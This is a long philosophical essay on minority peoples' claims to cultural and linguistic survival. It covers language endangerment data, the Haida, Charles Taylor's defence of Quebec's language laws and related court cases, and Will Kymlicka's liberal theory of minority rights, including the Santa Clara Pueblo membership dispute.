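# Cultural and linguistic survival as a claim to shape the values of future members

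## What does a group ask for when it claims a right to survive?

Many minority peoples within larger states hold that they may act now so that their descendants will still speak their language, belong to the group or live by its values. This is a survival claim. French-speaking Quebecers, Catalans, Māori, many Indigenous nations of North America, and religious communities such as the Amish all make one. Most of them expect to have grandchildren, but they worry that those grandchildren will speak the majority's language, see the world as the majority does, and think of the old ways, if at all, as something their ancestors did. Survival in this sense depends on transmission, the passing of language, practices and values from one generation to the next, and transmission works on children, who have no say in whether the group makes the claim.

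Political philosophers have argued about such claims since the 1980s, mostly as part of a wider debate over multiculturalism. Some of the difficulty comes from the word "survive", since two groups that both ask to survive may want quite different things from the state and may have different ideas of what has to last.

### How much a group can ask for

In KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages*, a Reuters story of July 2026, the Yale linguist Claire Bowern says a language disappears when someone kills its speakers, when they shift to another language, or when someone forces them to shift. A claim to non-interference covers the killing and the forcing. It asks that nobody use force to stop a group from passing on its language, which rules out banning the language, punishing children for speaking it, and removing children from their families. Until 1991 Turkish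 law forbade people to speak Kurdish in public, and a Kurd who objected to the ban was asking only for non-interference. Some theorists think a state should grant minority groups nothing more. Chandran Kukathas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), argues that it should tolerate them by leaving them alone.

Non-interference does not prevent language loss when speakers change languages without being forced. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, stress that a people often loses its language without its population shrinking, because its members adopt another one, a process linguists call language shift. If the schools, the courts and the better jobs all use the majority's language, parents can work out which language will serve their children. Many groups therefore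 claim fair support from the state, something like what it already gives the majority's language or way of life. Switzerland, for example, recognizes Romansh as a national language although fewer than 1% of its people speak it. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gives the best-known defence of the claim to fair support, which starts from the fact that a state has to run its schools in some language and so cannot be neutral.

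A group may go further and ask for policies to ensure that it still has members in fifty or a hundred years. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defends Quebec's language laws on this ground, saying that they "actively seek to create members of the community".

Fair support and a claim to future members are easy to confuse, because both can lead to the same school budget. They differ in what counts as success. A claim to non-interference succeeds if outsiders leave the group alone, and a claim to fair support succeeds if the minority is treated fairly compared with the majority. If young people then drift away from a well-funded language, that is sad for the people who love it, but the state has done its part. A group that claims future members cannot accept this result, because its claim fails if the young drift away, however fairly everybody behaved.

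According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture*, Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal distinguish a right to carry on a way of life without interference, a right to have the majority recognize it, and a right to the majority's active backing so that the culture can flourish. Recognition can be purely symbolic, and it counts here as one form of fair support. Even active backing doesn't guarantee a culture's survival, since people can still leave a culture that the state strongly backs.

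How much a group asks of outsiders is a poor guide to how strongly it shapes its own children. In the 1970s some American Amish communities asked to take their children out of school at fourteen, although the law required attendance until sixteen. They asked only for an exemption, not for money or recognition, and they got it. They wanted it because they thought two more years of school would lead more of the young to leave, and the Amish way of life might then die out. Their request for non-interference by the state was therefore also a policy for making their children into future members.

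### What is supposed to last

A group, its language and its values quite often survive or disappear separately, though discussions of cultural survival tend to treat them as one package. The United Nations' *2026 theme* page for International Mother Language Day is typical in saying that when a language fades, traditions, memory and distinctive ways of thinking go with it. This is partly true. People often pass on a language together with religious practices, kinship systems and social institutions, according to the Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026), and a ceremony that exists only in one language is unlikely to outlive the last person who can perform it.

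A group can keep its identity after losing its language. Ethnologue, SIL Global's catalogue of the world's languages, classes a language as dormant if it has no proficient speakers but an ethnic community still treats it as part of its identity, and as extinct if no community does. Its editors list about 337 dormant languages and 454 extinct ones, according to *Πού βρίσκονται οι πιο απειλούμενες γλώσσες στον κόσμο;* (2026), a report by the Greek news site in.gr. In Ireland, most people switched to English, largely in the nineteenth century, but they remained Irish and overwhelmingly Catholic.

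Groups can also stay distinct when their members' values differ little. The political theorist Margaret Moore gives the example of Northern Ireland, where Catholics and Protestants have fought over which people they belong to, yet surveys show considerable overlap in what they value. On her reading, they share most of a culture but differ in identity.

Someone can also have a group's language and way of life without being a member. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American nation in New Mexico, denied membership to the children of women who married outside the group. Julia Martinez challenged the rule, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Her children had grown up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa, so by any test of language or custom its culture had survived in them, even though its rule excluded them.

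A group that wants to survive has to decide what to keep, because each choice requires different policies. It needs children who hear its language daily if it wants to keep the language. It needs rules about who belongs, and perhaps about marriage, if it wants to keep a membership. If it wants to keep a set of values, it has to influence what its descendants come to believe is good, which is harder to do and to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on culture similarly distinguishes preserving a group as a distinct entity from preserving the practices and values that its members think central at a given moment. A separate question is whether a group that has changed most of its practices is still the same culture.

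### How many languages are at risk

Languages are the only one of these things that anyone counts systematically, so the evidence on scale is about languages. The most quoted figure is that one dies every two weeks. Boissonneault and Hammarström (2026), in *What do we know about the language extinction rate?*, traced it to its source. In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss suggested that children were no longer learning half of the world's roughly 6,000 languages, or at least that half would disappear within a century. His regional counts pointed to half, but his global data pointed to 20% at most, and he settled the matter by asking two colleagues for their guesses. In 2000 David Crystal, as an illustration, divided 3,000 languages by a hundred years and got about one every two weeks, which journalists took for a measurement.

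Better data now exist. UNESCO's 2010 atlas classifies 1,663 languages as no longer passed on by parents at all, about 24% of the languages then known. Ethnologue's 2025 edition lists 1,164, about 16%. Boissonneault and Hammarström therefore put the share of languages that children no longer learn at 16% to 24%, a third to a half of what Krauss supposed.

There are also much higher estimates, which use a wider definition of endangerment. Ethnologue's editors count a language as endangered once its users begin to teach and speak a more dominant language to their children, so the total includes languages that some children still learn at home. In the 2026 edition, 3,226 of 7,170 languages (45%) meet that definition, according to Daily Thanthi's *உலகளவில் 3,226 மொழிகள் அழியும் அபாயம்*, a Tamil newspaper report. Bromham and colleagues, using a similar scale for 6,511 spoken languages, found that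 37% were endangered. The claim that nearly half of all languages are endangered therefore means that transmission has begun to weaken in nearly half, and it has stopped in perhaps a fifth.

The speed of loss is less certain. Researchers who count recorded disappearances get one language every six to thirteen weeks. Boissonneault and Hammarström think these counts are too low because the loss of an undocumented language goes unrecorded, and because catalogues still list languages as living based on fieldwork from the 1990s. One team's count excluded 191 languages that had ten or fewer speakers in sources from 2006 or earlier. A rate of one language every two weeks is probably too fast, but the true rate is unknown.

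Bowern and her co-authors modelled the number of languages over the past 12,000 years and found that it peaked in the tens of thousands between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, compared with about 7,500 today. In their model, the decline began with the growth of large states and empires, long before European colonialism made it worse. The model relies on population estimates and assumptions about group size, so its details could easily be wrong. If the outline is right, a defender of small languages can point out how little remains, while a sceptic can reply that a great many people alive today must descend from speakers of a vanished language and that few of them miss it.

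### The Haida

The Haida are an Indigenous nation from Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off the coast of British Columbia. Their language has no proven relatives, and the few people who learned it as their first language are mostly old. In *Projected speaker numbers and dormancy risks of Canada’s Indigenous languages*, Boissonneault, Tallman and colleagues (2025) used five Canadian censuses to project speaker numbers for 27 languages, including Haida. For each language, they estimated how many children the average adult speaker raises in it, extended the trend, and simulated the population 3,000 times with births and deaths varying partly by chance. They estimated a 74.4% risk that Haida will have no speakers by 2101.

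Non-interference would have required Canada not to run its residential schools, which forcibly separated thousands of Indigenous children from their languages for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Today it would require that no authority take Haida children away from the language again, and that the Haida remain free to teach in it as they see fit. A determined community can do a lot with that freedom. National Geographic describes a language nest, an immersion school for small children, that a Mohawk community built on a Māori model. Its founder sums up the advice she got from the Māori language leader Sir Tīmoti Kāretu as "Don't wait for money, don't wait for anyone's approval". But even if Canada leaves the Haida entirely alone from now on, that comes too late to change the fact that the generation that should have taught today's parents never learned the language well enough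 to do so.

Fair support would require money and institutions for immersion nests, teacher training, schooling in Haida, and recordings of the remaining speakers. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called for language revitalization funding in 2015, and progress since has been uneven. It is not obvious how much funding would be fair. Equal spending per speaker would give Haida next to nothing, because it has so few speakers. Giving Haida families an equal opportunity to raise a child in the language would cost far more per child than English schooling does. Many would add that Canada owes the larger sum anyway, as repair for what residential schools did, an argument that rests on past wrongs as well as present equality.

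Support also depends on who governs. Te reo Māori, the Māori language, is an official language of New Zealand and is protected under the Treaty of Waitangi, according to *Revitalising te reo Māori*, a page from Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development. Yet *Revernacularisation of te reo Māori and critical pedagogies in kōhanga reo* (Skerrett and Ritchie, 2025) describes the government's proposed changes to the Māori Language Act as part of an ideological assault on Māori rights. That account is partisan, but a group that has seen support come and go might understandably want firmer protection.

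A claim to future members would set the Haida a target of about one child raised in the language per adult speaker, which Boissonneault and colleagues calculate is enough for a language to renew itself. (The familiar figure of 2.1 children is per woman, whereas this one counts fathers too.) Haida cannot reach that target through its present speakers, most of whom are past the age of having children. Younger adults would have to learn the language, use it at home, and have children who did the same. The projection excludes this possibility because it assumes that children learn a language only from their parents, so 74.4% is the risk if families carry on as they have and schools produce no new speakers.

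A government could try to ensure that the Haida language survives by making Haida immersion the only publicly funded schooling for Haida children, or by requiring the language for public jobs and for a vote in the nation's affairs. These examples illustrate what the claim would require if persuasion failed, and do not describe Haida policy. Each would put pressure on Haida parents who might prefer English, and on children who had not chosen either language.

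### From a people's survival to a civilization's values

A state can set such targets for values as well as for the number of speakers. New Zealand's government wants at least 85% of New Zealanders to value te reo Māori as a key part of national identity by 2040, according to Te Puni Kōkiri's language strategy, *Maihi Karauna*. This is a goal about what future citizens, most of them not Māori, will care about, though it is a mild one that most people would call benign.

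Two terms help in thinking about such aims on a larger scale. Value drift is change, for better or worse, in what a society or its successors value. The spread of religious toleration in Europe was value drift, and its disappearance would be too. Value lock-in is the fixing of one set of values so firmly that later generations cannot change it. A society could use schools, monuments and hard-to-amend constitutions to resist drift and still be far from lock-in, but it would have to achieve lock-in to rule out drift altogether.

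Minority peoples claim that they may shape the next generation so that some of their culture or language continues. Could a whole civilization use the same reasoning to justify protecting its current values from the changes that advanced AI might bring? A good argument for leaving the Haida alone, or for funding their schools, would not by itself show that anyone may decide what people a century from now will value.

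## Why does Charles Taylor defend laws meant to produce future French-speakers?

Quebec is a mostly French-speaking province in a mostly English-speaking country, and since the 1970s its governments have used the law to keep it French-speaking, mainly through the 1977 Charter of the French Language, known as Bill 101. Taylor discusses three of the charter's rules in his early 1990s essay *The Politics of Recognition*. Francophones and immigrants could not send their children to English-language schools, businesses with more than fifty employees had to run in French, and commercial signs had to be in French only. Quebecers call the goal behind these rules *survivance*, meaning remaining a French-speaking people, and Taylor uses the word in the same sense.

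Taylor was writing during a constitutional dispute. In 1982 Canada had adopted the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a bill of rights that allows judges to strike down laws. A proposed amendment, the Meech Lake accord, would have recognized Quebec as a "distinct society" and had judges interpret the Charter in that light. Many English-speaking Canadians opposed the accord, and it failed in 1990. Taylor thought that some of them were simply prejudiced against Quebec, but that there was also a serious philosophical objection. The objection was that a society with collective goals may have to override individual rights, and that a government pursuing a goal on behalf of one national group seems to discriminate, because some of its citizens will always fall outside the group. The schooling rule seemed to confirm this, since it let Canadian anglophones choose English schools but not francophones.

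### The neutral state

Taylor takes the theory behind this objection from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and calls it procedural liberalism. Dworkin distinguishes people's substantive moral commitments, which are their views about what makes a life good (piety, family loyalty or artistic achievement, for example), from their procedural commitment to deal fairly and equally with one another whatever those views are. According to Dworkin, only the procedural commitment unites a liberal society, which as a society takes no position on how people should live.

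Ronald Dworkin bases state neutrality about the good life on equal respect. People in a modern society disagree about how to live, so any official view would belong to some citizens, probably the majority, and not to others. A government that passed laws to make people pious would in effect tell atheists that it values their outlook less. Taylor traces this argument to Kant. If human dignity lies mainly in each person's ability to work out for herself how to live, a state that ranks some people's conclusions above others' fails to respect that ability.

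Taylor plainly acknowledges that Quebec breaks Dworkin's rule of state neutrality. Its governments treat it as axiomatic that the survival and flourishing of French culture is a good thing. A francophone couple in Montreal might want English schooling for their daughter because they expect it to help her career, while a neighbour wants people on the street still to be speaking French in 2100. A neutral state should not prefer the neighbour's hope to the couple's ambition, but Quebec does so through Bill 101.

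### Why French is not like clean air

Taylor thinks Quebec's language laws aim to do more than preserve French as a resource for whoever wants it. A procedural liberal could try to justify Bill 101 on that narrower ground without taking sides, just as governments protect clean air and parks because people with very different aims can all use them. Taylor thinks this might describe some of Canada's federal policy of bilingualism, but Quebec also wants there to be people in the future who will want to use French. Its policies "create members of the community", for instance by ensuring that future generations go on identifying as French-speakers, so they can't be described as just a service to people who already exist.

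Quebec can't justify these laws by appealing to what future Quebecers will want, because the laws shape those wants. If the laws work, most Quebecers in 2100 will probably be glad to speak French, but if Quebec had never passed them, many people there would speak English and be just as content. Taylor therefore needs some other reason to call the survival of French good, and he accepts this. The liberalism he prefers rests on judgments about the good life, and the integrity of cultures has an important place in those judgments.

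Taylor gives little argument for the judgments themselves. He says that he obviously endorses this kind of liberalism but cannot argue for it in the essay, so he mainly defends the weaker conclusion that a state can pursue cultural survival and still be liberal. The nearest thing to a positive case comes earlier, where he argues that people work out who they are in conversation with others, using languages (in a broad sense that includes art and gesture) that they learn from those close to them. This explains why a Quebecer would suffer if French disappeared around her, but not why her great-grandchildren would need French, since they could work out who they were in English. Chénier (2003), in *Charles Taylor et l'abandon de la survivance*, recounts a similar objection by the Quebec philosopher Dominique Leydet, that what a culture does for a person's identity cannot justify prolonging that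 culture indefinitely.

Taylor makes a better argument when he remarks that people can seek some goods only together. A French-speaking society is such a good, because no family can supply it alone. Suppose that most parents want to live in a French-speaking Quebec, but each, taking everyone else's choice as given, does slightly better by picking an English school. They could all choose sensibly and end up with a province that few of them wanted. A law that binds everyone solves this problem by giving existing people what they want, which even Dworkin might accept. But the argument does not apply if parents, or their grown children, would rather live in English, and *survivance* is meant to hold in that case too.

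### What the goal does not license

Taylor limits what a majority may do for the sake of survival. He argues that a society can organize itself around a shared idea of the good life and remain liberal if it respects people who do not share that idea and protects everyone's fundamental rights. Those rights include life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion, and a state should never infringe them. He distinguishes them from privileges and immunities, which are important but which a state may restrict for strong reasons of public policy. He counts commercial signs in the language of one's choice among the privileges, and thinks it dangerous to speak of a fundamental right to them. He holds that habeas corpus must apply in the same way whatever the local culture.

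It is unclear whether this distinction is principled or simply allows what Quebec was already doing. Taylor's only criterion is historical. The fundamental liberties are those that people have recognized as fundamental since the beginning of the liberal tradition, whereas many rights to uniform treatment have "sprung up in modern cultures of judicial review". But a right's age is a poor guide to its importance. Early liberals mostly denied women the vote, and equal treatment regardless of race or sex came into constitutional law late, so a strict reading would let a state restrict it for the sake of cultural survival. Taylor surely doesn't want that result, but his criterion does not exclude it. Pierre-Yves Bonin, another critic whom Chénier discusses, complains that Taylor doesn't draw a clear enough boundary between state action and individual rights.

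The historical test also doesn't settle the case Taylor applies it to. Free speech is as old as liberalism, but the dispute was over whether a shop sign counts as speech.

### *Ford v. Quebec*

In 1984 a group of retailers challenged the ban on English signs, and the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada as *Ford c. Québec (Procureur général)* (1988). According to Beaudoin's *Ford Case* (2015), the judges held that freedom of expression covers commercial expression and includes the freedom to choose one's language. The merchants' signs therefore fell under a right that Taylor counts as fundamental.

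Section 1 of the Charter still lets governments place reasonable limits on rights if they can justify them. In a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company, the judges called the aim of Quebec's language policy "a serious and legitimate one" and cited concern about the survival of French. They also accepted that signs were relevant to that aim, since Quebec wanted its *visage linguistique*, the face that its streets present to the public, to reflect its French-speaking majority. But they found that Quebec had not shown it needed to exclude other languages altogether. A rule requiring French to be clearly predominant would have been justifiable.

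Taylor notes that the judges would have let Quebec outlaw English-only signs. He and the court classify the choice of a sign's language differently, but both allow a state to restrict it so that French survives. The court's method is easier to defend. Taylor sorts rights first and asks for a strong reason afterwards, and he never says whether Quebec's reason was strong enough to justify the French-only rule. The judges compared that rule with a milder one requiring French in larger letters, which would still let a merchant address her customers in English. Taylor could adopt this test with little change to his view, except that he would have to give up the idea that shop signs lie outside fundamental freedom.

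Quebec's government did not accept the ruling. Section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature shield a law from certain Charter rights for five years at a time. Quebec used the clause to pass Bill 178, which kept outdoor signs in French only (Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages, *The Supreme Court of Canada declares void Quebec's provisions on French-only signage*). The override lapsed in 1993, and Quebec then passed Bill 86, which required French to predominate, much as the judges had suggested.

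### Religious symbols and the override

Bill 21, a 2019 Quebec law, bans teachers, police officers, judges and other officials in positions of authority from wearing religious symbols at work. It tests the limits Taylor sets better than shop signs do, because it restricts a liberty that nobody can plausibly call a privilege. Its supporters also appeal to a collective goal, but this one is a value, state secularism. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that it fits Quebec's "legitimate and historical desire" for a secular state, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026).

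Taylor counts the free practice of religion among the fundamental liberties, so by his account a ban on headscarves should be out of bounds even if most Quebecers see secularism as part of their identity. In an interview with Tiflati, in *Muslims in Quebec, Belonging to an Intercultural Society*, he says he was passionately against the Charter of Values, a 2013 proposal that would have banned conspicuous religious symbols for public employees. Treating only some liberties as fundamental lets him defend compulsory French schooling and reject a ban on headscarves, although a majority might support both in the name of its identity.

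Canada's constitution, however, protects a different set of rights from the one Taylor calls untouchable. The notwithstanding clause can suspend freedom of religion and expression, the right to life and liberty, and even habeas corpus, but not the right to vote or the right of official-language minorities to schooling in their language. That is why Quebec's ban on headscarves stands, while all seven judges struck down the part of Bill 21 that made elected members of the legislature uncover their faces. The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane thinks the headscarf ban so obviously violated religious freedom that the government invoked the clause from the start. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong* (2026), he treats the case as a dispute more about the clause than about religion.

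A bill that Québec solidaire (2026), a left-wing party, introduced in May would bring the law somewhat nearer to Taylor's view. It would confine the override to serious threats to the population and to protecting French and Indigenous languages, and would require a two-thirds majority in the legislature. But the bill's limits depend on the government's purpose, whereas Taylor's depend on the liberty at stake. A future government with enough votes could still use the override to censor English newspapers to save French, which Taylor would forbid however much it helped the language.

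### Quebec's language law in 2026

The most important successor to Bill 101 is Bill 96, which Quebec passed in 2022 to make French the province's "official and common language". It expanded the powers of the provincial language office, and the government invoked the notwithstanding clause before anyone could challenge the law in court. Mondaq's *Bill 96* describes the law's effect on Chantal Larouche, whose firm had helped businesses adopt French since 2005. Under the new law, only members of a company's own management may represent it before the language office, so the office stopped dealing with her. In 2025 the Superior Court found the office's strict reading of the rule not unreasonable, and the case went to the Court of Appeal.

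A Charter override lasts five years, so Quebec has to decide by June 2027 whether to renew the one protecting Bill 96. In May 2026 the premier, Christine Fréchette, moved to renew it early, which would also force the Liberals to take a position before the October election, according to *Fréchette to renew Charter override clause for language law as legislature resumes* (Global News, 2026). Her language minister presented the renewal as an act of national affirmation in *Un geste d'affirmation nationale pour la langue officielle du Québec, le français* (Cabinet du ministre de la Langue française, 2026). In June her government tabled a bill to extend the schooling rule to vocational training and adult education. Announcing the bill in *Promesse tenue* (Cabinet de la première ministre, 2026), Fréchette said that protecting Quebec's identity meant perpetuating its culture.

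Her party then lost the election. The Parti Québécois, which favours independence, now governs with a minority of seats, and HeadTopics' *Quebec Plans 2027 Bill to Reform French Language Charter* reports that the new government also intends to renew the override. It also plans to restrict English-language CEGEPs, the colleges Quebecers attend after high school, to students who already have the right to English schooling. Pascal Bérubé, the minister responsible, made a survival claim with no end date when he said he was counting on everybody to make sure that French "is there forever". The Conservatives, the Liberals and Québec solidaire oppose the plan, and the government needs the support of at least one opposition party to pass it.

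The CEGEP plan affects a group that Taylor's examples leave out. Students usually start CEGEP at seventeen and finish as adults, and both the Conservatives and Québec solidaire object that adults should choose the language of their own education. Someone has to choose a school language for a six-year-old, but a government that chooses for a nineteen-year-old overrules a decision she has already made. Education is not on Taylor's list of fundamental liberties, so he would presumably ask only whether the state had a strong enough reason. Someone who cares about the student's own judgment would want the distinction between children and adults to matter more than it does in Taylor's account.

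Opponents of Bill 96 are still waiting for a hearing. The Task Force on Linguistic Policy, which promotes bilingualism, filed its brief more than two years ago, and its president, Andrew Caddell, suspects that the government was waiting for the ruling on Bill 21. That ruling helps both sides. The judges confirmed that a legislature may invoke the notwithstanding clause pre-emptively, so Bill 96 looks safe for as long as Quebec keeps renewing its use of the clause. But four of the seven also held that courts may declare that a law infringes Charter rights even while the clause keeps it in force, according to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's summary. A different majority of four declined to make such a declaration about Bill 21. Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that lawyers expect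 more challenges to shielded laws. A court might now declare that Bill 96 violates free expression while leaving it in force.

Bill 96 has also tested Taylor's requirement that a society respect those who do not share its goal. In September 2026 a judge ordered bilingual information cards for the provincial election, after the electoral office had decided to issue them only in French. Caddell says the office had asked for permission to include English since 2023, but the government kept refusing. The government thought a QR code would be enough for English-speakers, and Caddell replied that many people who speak no French are elderly, poor or without a smartphone. Laval News' *Quebec civil court judge forces government to issue bilingual election information cards* gives mainly his side. Even so, it is hard to see how French-only voting instructions help to produce future French-speakers,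 and they burden citizens whom Taylor's model is supposed to protect.

### From survivance to participation

Taylor may since have moved away from the argument of his essay, according to Chénier, who cites an article Taylor published in the Montreal newspaper *Le Devoir* in 1999. In it Taylor names three essential elements of Quebec's political identity: an ethic of human rights, equality and democracy; French as the public language; and a certain relationship to Quebec's history. He says all three must be open to challenge, especially in a society that renews itself through immigration, because newcomers should have a say in redefining the country. He now defends French on the ground that citizens who make decisions together must deliberate together, and need a common language to do so. Chénier calls this a shift from a liberalism of *survivance* to one of participation, and partly a return,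 since Taylor had already stressed participation in the 1980s.

If Chénier is right, the change weakens Taylor's position more than it seems to. The need for a common language justifies teaching French to immigrants today, because Quebecers already conduct their politics in French, and it does so without favouring anyone's ancestors. Leydet had already proposed a similar neutral defence of French. But a province that switched to English over four generations would also end up with a common language, so the argument offers only limited grounds for objecting to a slow, unforced shift. In a related criticism, Chénier warns that Taylor, who distrusts purely instrumental reasoning, risks reducing French to a tool of political communication.

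The word "abandon" in Chénier's title is probably too strong. Chénier relies on one newspaper article and on the fact that Taylor no longer spoke of the culture of "our ancestors", and his wording is often tentative. Taylor's later statements also move away from his old view, but they keep more of it than Chénier allows. In *The Fragility of Pluralism*, Taylor (2014) says that Quebecers cannot indefinitely share an identity that draws on their past, and that they must redefine it "not just once, but repeatedly". In the interview with Tiflati, he still insists that Quebec has an original francophone culture at its centre, and that Canadian multiculturalism, which gives no historic culture that place, does not suit Quebec. He wants everyone now living in Quebec, including immigrants, to have an equal part in changing that culture.

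This is easier to reconcile with the essay if one separates the language from the values. Quebecers could keep teaching their children French and still expect them to rethink what being a Quebecer involves. Taylor's examples are feminism and gay rights, which changed the common culture. His later view mainly concerns the survival of the language and leaves the rest open to revision. That partly answers Jürgen Habermas and Kwame Anthony Appiah, who worry about the freedom of the descendants, but francophone children still cannot choose their school language. Taylor told Tiflati that Quebecers who fear being changed by immigrants are worried about the wrong group, because "these minorities will change us less than our children".

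## How much protection does Will Kymlicka's liberal argument give a minority culture?

Will Kymlicka's argument gives a minority culture less protection than Taylor's does, but it starts from premises that more liberals accept. Taylor wants a state to be free to treat a culture's survival as a good in itself, whereas Kymlicka considers only what a culture does for the people who live in it. In Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Will Kymlicka on the Challenges of Multiculturalism* (2014), Kymlicka recalls hearing Taylor and Dworkin, who disagreed about Quebec, agree at a seminar that nobody could defend special rights for the Québécois or for Aboriginal peoples on the basis of liberal equality. This worried him because he believed in liberal equality and also thought these rights fundamental to Canada. His first book, *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), tries to show that Taylor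 and Dworkin were both wrong, and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) develops the argument into a full theory of minority rights.

### From freedom to language rights

Kymlicka begins with the liberal idea that people should be free to decide how to live and to change their minds. To do that they need options, which nobody invents alone. A teenager who wonders whether to become a nurse, a priest or a farmer has learned from the people around her, in a particular language, what these lives involve and why someone might want them. Kymlicka therefore calls her culture a context of choice. He means a societal culture, which *Politics in the Vernacular* (Kymlicka 2001) defines as one with its own territory and a common language that people use in schools, the media, law, the economy and government. This differs from the anthropologist's sense of culture as shared customs, so Christians, atheists,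 farmers and socialists can all belong to the same societal culture.

The second step in Kymlicka's argument is that a state cannot treat culture as it treats religion, leaving people to pursue their own in private. A government can do without an official church, but it has to run its schools and courts in some language, which gives people who grew up speaking that language an advantage. Many liberals thought the state could stay out of culture, and the political theorist Michael Walzer gave the United States as the clearest example, since its constitution names no official language. Kymlicka replies that American politicians drew the boundaries of the states, and timed their admission to the union, so that English-speakers would be a majority in every one. American law also requires children to learn English at school, and immigrants under fifty to learn it before they become citizens.

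Kymlicka then uses Dworkin's own theory of equality to argue that this advantage is unjust. Dworkin holds that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their bad luck. He illustrates a fair distribution by imagining shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources at an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend. Kymlicka's 1989 book adds a second, smaller ship, whose passengers belong to a different nation. Everyone gets a fair share at the auction, but the smaller group then has to spend much of its share on maintaining a society in its own language, which the larger group gets for free. Since nobody chooses which nation to be born into, the minority has a claim to compensation if Dworkin's principle is right.

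Ordinary individual rights don't meet this claim. Suppose that thousands of people from the majority move into a minority's homeland. Each has a right to move there and vote, and in time they outvote the locals and change the language of the schools without violating anyone's rights. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, names three areas in which individual rights leave national minorities unprotected: settlement policy, language policy, and the power of a central government to redraw a minority's boundaries or reduce its powers.

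For Kymlicka, the protection a group can claim depends on how it became part of the state. National minorities, such as the Québécois and the Māori, had their own societal cultures when a larger state absorbed them, and he thinks they have a right to govern themselves. Immigrants mostly left theirs by choice, so they can claim fair terms of integration, including exemptions from rules that burden their customs, but not a territory to govern.

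Kukathas (2002), in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, doubts that Kymlicka can rely so heavily on this distinction between national minorities and immigrant groups. The Chinese minority in Malaysia has its own schools, newspapers and businesses, yet it counts as an immigrant group. The Ngarrindjeri people of South Australia count as a national minority, although Kukathas describes them as having shared memories but no institutions that embody their culture. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On* (2016), Kymlicka argues that letting immigrants govern part of a country would allow them to colonize it, as European settlers did in the Americas. That is a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but it depends on who took whose land, whereas his earlier argument depended on who has a working societal culture.

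### Protection from outsiders and power over members

Any right that lets a group protect itself might also let its leaders control its members, so Kymlicka's best-known distinction separates external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from the decisions of the larger society. For example, many Indigenous peoples hold reserve land in common so that richer outsiders cannot buy it up. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members to dissent or change. *Multicultural Citizenship* gives the example of a Pueblo government that denied housing benefits to members who had become Protestants.

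Kymlicka accepts external protections when they make groups more equal, since they make up for a disadvantage that the minority did not choose. He opposes them when they let one group dominate another, as in apartheid South Africa, where whites were less than a fifth of the population and held 87% of the land. He rejects internal restrictions except in extreme circumstances. He wants to protect a culture because it enables its members to choose how to live, and internal restrictions take away some of that choice. A minority government may still tax its members or make them serve on juries, as any other government does, but it may not take away their basic civil and political liberties.

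Many measures both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. If nobody can sell reserve land, nobody can mortgage it either, so residents find it harder to borrow money. Kymlicka regards this as a side effect of a justified protection. Quebec's Bill 101 is harder to classify. Jacob Levy, in his list of the kinds of cultural rights that groups claim, puts Quebec's restrictions on English among the rules aimed at outsiders, and they do bind companies that would rather operate in English. But the schooling rule also binds francophone parents. One could argue that it protects these parents from outside pressure, since they want English schools only because English-speakers have more economic power. But almost every reason to leave a small culture owes something to the strength of a large one, so a government could use this argument to describe any internal restriction as an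 external protection.

A better test is what the rule does to the member, whatever the source of the pressure on her. Francophone parents in Quebec may still teach their children English at home, campaign against Bill 101 and vote for a party that would repeal it. They lose the option of publicly funded English schooling, which matters to them, but they keep the liberties they could use to change the law. By contrast, the Protestants in Kymlicka's example lost their housing benefits because of what they believed.

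### The Santa Clara Pueblo

Julia Martinez's challenge to the Santa Clara Pueblo's membership rule is a harder test of the distinction. The rule, which the Pueblo's council passed in 1939, excluded the children of women who married outsiders but admitted the children of men who did. It also barred outsiders from joining by naturalization, so the Navajo man Martinez married in 1941 could not become a member. Her children could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office, or inherit her home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after she died.

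Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, a federal law that forbids tribes to deny anyone within their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge sided with the Pueblo. He thought membership rules were basic to its survival, and that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditional values would promote that survival, since they have to live with the decision. The appeals court disagreed, because the rule was recent, discriminated by sex, and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran.

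The Pueblo won again in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), but the justices did not decide whether its rule was fair. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Act binds tribes, but that a person can enforce it in federal court only by challenging her detention. For anything else she has to rely on the tribe's own institutions. According to a footnote in the opinion, judicial authority at Santa Clara lay with the tribal council, which had passed the rule.

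The rule is partly an external protection. The Pueblo had about 1,200 members living on the reservation, next to 150 to 200 non-members, and it held land in common. If outsiders could gain votes and land by marrying in, a community of that size might lose control of both. The rule is also an internal restriction, because it heavily burdens a woman's choice of husband but not a man's choice of wife. It can be both because it affects a husband who is an outsider and a wife who is a member.

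Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions is still useful, because we can ask which part of the rule serves which purpose. The Pueblo could have guarded its land with a rule that treated sons and daughters alike, such as admitting a member's children only if they grew up on the reservation. Treating the sexes differently adds little protection from outsiders, so on Kymlicka's principles it is unjust. A defender of the rule might answer that, as the trial judge found, it reflects patriarchal values that still mattered in tribal life. But then its purpose is to uphold a value that some members reject, which makes it an internal restriction.

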